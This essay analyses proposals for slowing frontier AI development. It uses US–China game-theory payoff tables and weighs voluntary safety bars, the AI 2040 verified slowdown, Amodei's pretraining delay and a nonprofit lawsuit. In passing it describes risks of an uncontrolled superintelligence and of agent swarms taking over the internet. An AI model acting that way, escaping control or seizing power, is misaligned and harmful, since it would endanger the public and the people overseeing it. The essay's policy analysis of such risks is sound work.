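Game theory can show what Bessent's argument assumes. Suppose the United States and China each choose to race or to slow down, and score points for the result. The numbers here are invented. If there is no disaster, two countries that make the same choice share the lead and get 50 points each. If only one races, it gets 80 and the other gets 10. Both get zero in a disaster, which has a 10% chance if both slow down, 20% if one races and 30% if both do. Multiplying the points by the chance of avoiding disaster gives this table, with the American score first.

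| | China slows down | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US slows down** | 45, 45 | 8, 64 |
| **US races** | 64, 8 | 35, 35 |

The United States does better by racing whatever China does. It gets 64 instead of 45 if China slows down, and 35 instead of 8 if China races. China faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 35, although both would prefer the 45 they would get if both slowed down. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player's best choice leads to a result that is worse for both.

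The game changes if both governments come to believe the danger is higher, for example that the chance of disaster is 50% if one races and 60% if both do.

| | China slows down | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US slows down** | 45, 45 | 5, 40 |
| **US races** | 40, 5 | 20, 20 |

Racing against a country that has slowed down is no longer worthwhile, because it scores 40, while slowing down too scores 45. (With these scores, racing stops being worthwhile once the chance of disaster with one racer passes about 44%.) But racing is still the best response to a rival that races. Each country therefore wants to match the other, and its choice depends on what it expects the other to do. In this example, the United States should race if it thinks there is more than a one in four chance that China will. So even two governments convinced of the danger might race because they distrust each other.

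Verification helps in both games. In the second, it gives each country a reason to trust that the other has slowed down. In the first, it makes cheating less attractive. If inspectors detect cheating early enough for the other country to catch up, the cheater gets 35 instead of 64. If they succeed more than about two times in three, a country can expect less from cheating than the 45 it gets by keeping the agreement.

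Bessent is therefore right that the United States should race if China will race whatever happens. In the second table, this holds unless American racing pushes the chance of disaster above 90%. The weak point is his assumption that China's choice is fixed. In the second game it depends on what China expects America to do, and in the first a verified agreement could change it. He also treats falling behind as the worst possible outcome, but anyone who takes the risk of extinction seriously would consider extinction worse, because an uncontrolled superintelligence would threaten the country that built it as much as any other.

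Companies face the same problem. RogerDearnaley, a reader commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), explains why a worried company might keep developing AI. If it gives AI an 80% chance of going well when it leads the race and a 60% chance when a rival does, stopping alone makes the outlook worse. The reasoning is sound for one company, but every company can assume it is more careful than its rivals, and they cannot all be right.

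Several company leaders say they would slow down together. OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote that "pacing will be well worth this cost" and asked the government to help with international coordination. According to *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* (Goertzel, 2026), Musk quickly backed Amodei's call, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed it more cautiously. If they mean it, their situation is closer to the second game than to the first, and reliable checks on one another could be enough for them to slow down.

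### Four ways to slow down

| Proposal | Who would enforce it | Main cost | Premises it relies on most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pachocki's shared safety bars | Companies at first, then auditors, governments or international bodies | Time and sales for whoever slows down first | Control is lagging |
| The AI Futures Project's delay to 2040 | Governments, above all the American and Chinese | Years without the benefits of superintelligence | Control is lagging, AI speeds up AI, institutions are slow |
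| Amodei's measures | Anthropic now, a federal agency if Congress agrees | Weeks now, months under the proposed law | Control is lagging, AI speeds up AI |
| The nonprofits' lawsuit | A court in San Francisco | Frontier development at five American companies | Control is lagging |

The voluntary slowdowns Pachocki proposes would require the least from governments at first. They would last "until shared safety bars are established", as Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges 'Extreme Caution' With Pace of AI* quotes him. A safety bar would be a test or standard that a model must meet before its developer continues. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after the attack on Hugging Face, so a company can slow down without being ordered to.

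Such restraint works only if competitors join in, and new ones keep appearing. One start-up, Recursive Superintelligence, has raised $650 million to pursue self-improving AI, and another, Inherent, has raised $50 million. Competition law can also be an obstacle because it generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit output. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.

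### Superintelligence in 2040

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project followed *AI 2027* with *AI 2040*, a plan to delay superintelligence until that year. Axios' *First look* describes the plan's central proposal as a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China, as part of a deal among all the major powers. Several companies in several countries would advance slowly and in the open. Kokotajlo wants them to disclose "everything but the model weights", the numbers that make up a trained model, so that outsiders could check their safety work without being able to copy the models.

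Unlike voluntary slowdowns, this plan deals directly with the distrust in the two games, but it also asks for far more. Two governments that have yet to publish the terms of their "joint guardrails" would have to open their most valuable laboratories to inspection and maintain the agreement for 14 years. Kokotajlo and his co-authors know that Congress is gridlocked and that relations with China are tense. "We think it's still good to recommend what would actually be good," he told Axios, even to an audience that probably won't listen.

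In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) says he and his colleagues want the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China seems determined to race whatever happens, they think the United States should resume research, but as slowly as it can without losing, while trying to slow China down.

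### Amodei's measures of 30 November

Amodei had proposed three steps in September. Each company would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as its employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first. His essay of 30 November added some immediate measures and a fuller proposal for legislation.

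Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. It will also try waiting 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on more capable ones. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

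Lifland's group estimates that the training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though it thinks its model slightly understates the effect. The estimated effect is small because Anthropic's staff and agents can keep improving their methods while the big training run waits, and the delayed run can then use those improvements.

The two-week wait would do more if Anthropic kept to it for every new model, because it would repeatedly interrupt the loop in which each model helps to build the next. It would then delay the full automation of AI research by an estimated two weeks or so, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei wants a law with a longer wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend. Lifland expects that to delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five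 months. All these figures come from a forecasting model with very wide uncertainty, but the comparison between the measures is probably more reliable than any single figure. The comparison also depends on premise 3, because keeping a new model out of research would hardly slow anything if AI contributed little to its own development.

Amodei's proposed law would also require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators. The government could block a model's release, or even its training and internal use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. That power would supply the penalty that Karpf found missing. Lifland supports it but warns that disputes over how to use it seem unavoidable, because nobody can yet measure these risks well. He prefers a cap on the computing power that companies may spend on AI research. Officials can count chips more easily than they can judge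 whether a model's alignment has improved enough.

Some readers suspected the training delay was for show. One commenter on LessWrong asked whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and would use the time for later training anyway. Outsiders can't tell from the essay, but evaluators with access to the company's plans might. Investors did not treat the announcement as bad news, and Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

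### The lawsuit

On 12 November several nonprofits, including Public Citizen, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites warnings by the companies' leaders that the technology could threaten humanity (*OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, Claims Journal, November 2026).

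A successful suit would bind the companies without waiting for Congress. It assumes, contrary to premise 4, that existing law is already strong enough. The court would have to decide which models count as the most advanced and what a company must prove before it can resume, but it has no technical staff to test the models. An order would not bind Chinese developers, so the United States would be slowing down alone, the outcome that gives it the lowest score in both tables.

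The suit may also discourage chief executives from speaking frankly, since a company's lawyers will have a reason to advise against public warnings if these can be used as evidence against it. If the warnings stopped, the public would lose one of its few sources of information about unreleased systems.

### Patients and defenders

If AI speeds up medicine, slowing AI down would mean that some people die who could have been saved. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A year's delay could mean that many patients die before a cure arrives.

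For society as a whole, whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how much it reduces the danger. If the benefits of advanced AI would last for a century, postponing them by a year loses about 1% of them. The delay is then worthwhile on average if it cuts the chance of losing everything by more than one percentage point. Someone who puts the whole risk at 0.5% should refuse that trade, because the delay can't reduce the risk by enough. Someone who puts it at 10% has a good reason to accept if the year will be well used. Patients also need more than new discoveries. The pseudonymous 2026 post *dario, please!* on the blog POP RDI; RET; points out that tuberculosis has been curable for decades and still kills about a million people a year.

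Slowing down could also deprive defenders of AI they need against criminals. This objection is strongest against a ban on developing better models, especially if attackers can get equally good ones elsewhere. It hardly applies to Amodei's waiting period, which restricts only the use of a new model to make future models more capable. During those 60 to 90 days, the company could still use the new model to find and fix weaknesses in software.

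### How much of the lead a pause would use up

Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay by all of them would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead. If they used the time to secure their models, the delay might even protect the lead, because a rival who steals the weights catches up at once. Amodei also wants to slow China, and supports the Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills in Congress.

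A pause of several years, by contrast, would erase the lead within the first year. Lifland accepts this, so his group's plan depends on an agreement with China. The objection about rivals is therefore strong only against long delays that a country undertakes alone.

### Who would hold the power

Critics of the companies worry that a slowdown would protect those already in front. *dario, please!* accuses Amodei of wanting an exemption from competition law and restrictions on models that anyone can download, while asking the public to trust Anthropic and OpenAI as stewards. A small competitor would find it harder to pay for audits and evaluators than a company like Anthropic, which raised $81 billion from investors in November.

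*AI 2040* tries to avoid this by spreading power across more companies and countries and by making their work public. But the plan would need a body able to inspect data centres and punish violations worldwide, and that body would itself be very powerful. Power may also become concentrated without a slowdown, because a company whose AI improves itself fastest could leave all the others behind. The risk also depends on how a slowdown is designed, since a rule that applies only above a high threshold of computing power would spare small developers, unlike a licence for every model.

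### A plan that would work

Karpf says that Amodei's proposals have the "vague shape of a good idea" but fail when examined in detail. He adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. In a commentary on *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Downes (2026) doubts that the measures match the danger Amodei describes, a swarm of agents that could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. Downes cites a report that Anthropic had said a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" but achieve little else.

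The criticism that people warning about AI have no plan was fairer to Coxon, who named no law, than it is to Amodei's November essay or *AI 2040*, which both set out who should do what. Neither plan has the political support it needs, but governments are partly responsible for that.

Amodei and Lifland disagree more seriously about what the extra time would achieve. Amodei says slowing down made little sense in 2023, because studying alignment in the weak models of that time was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn far more from today's models, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks it would take many years to make the risk very small. Nobody can reliably estimate how long alignment research needs, but the two estimates lead to very different policies, because a slowdown of a year or two might just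 be possible without China and one of many years would not.
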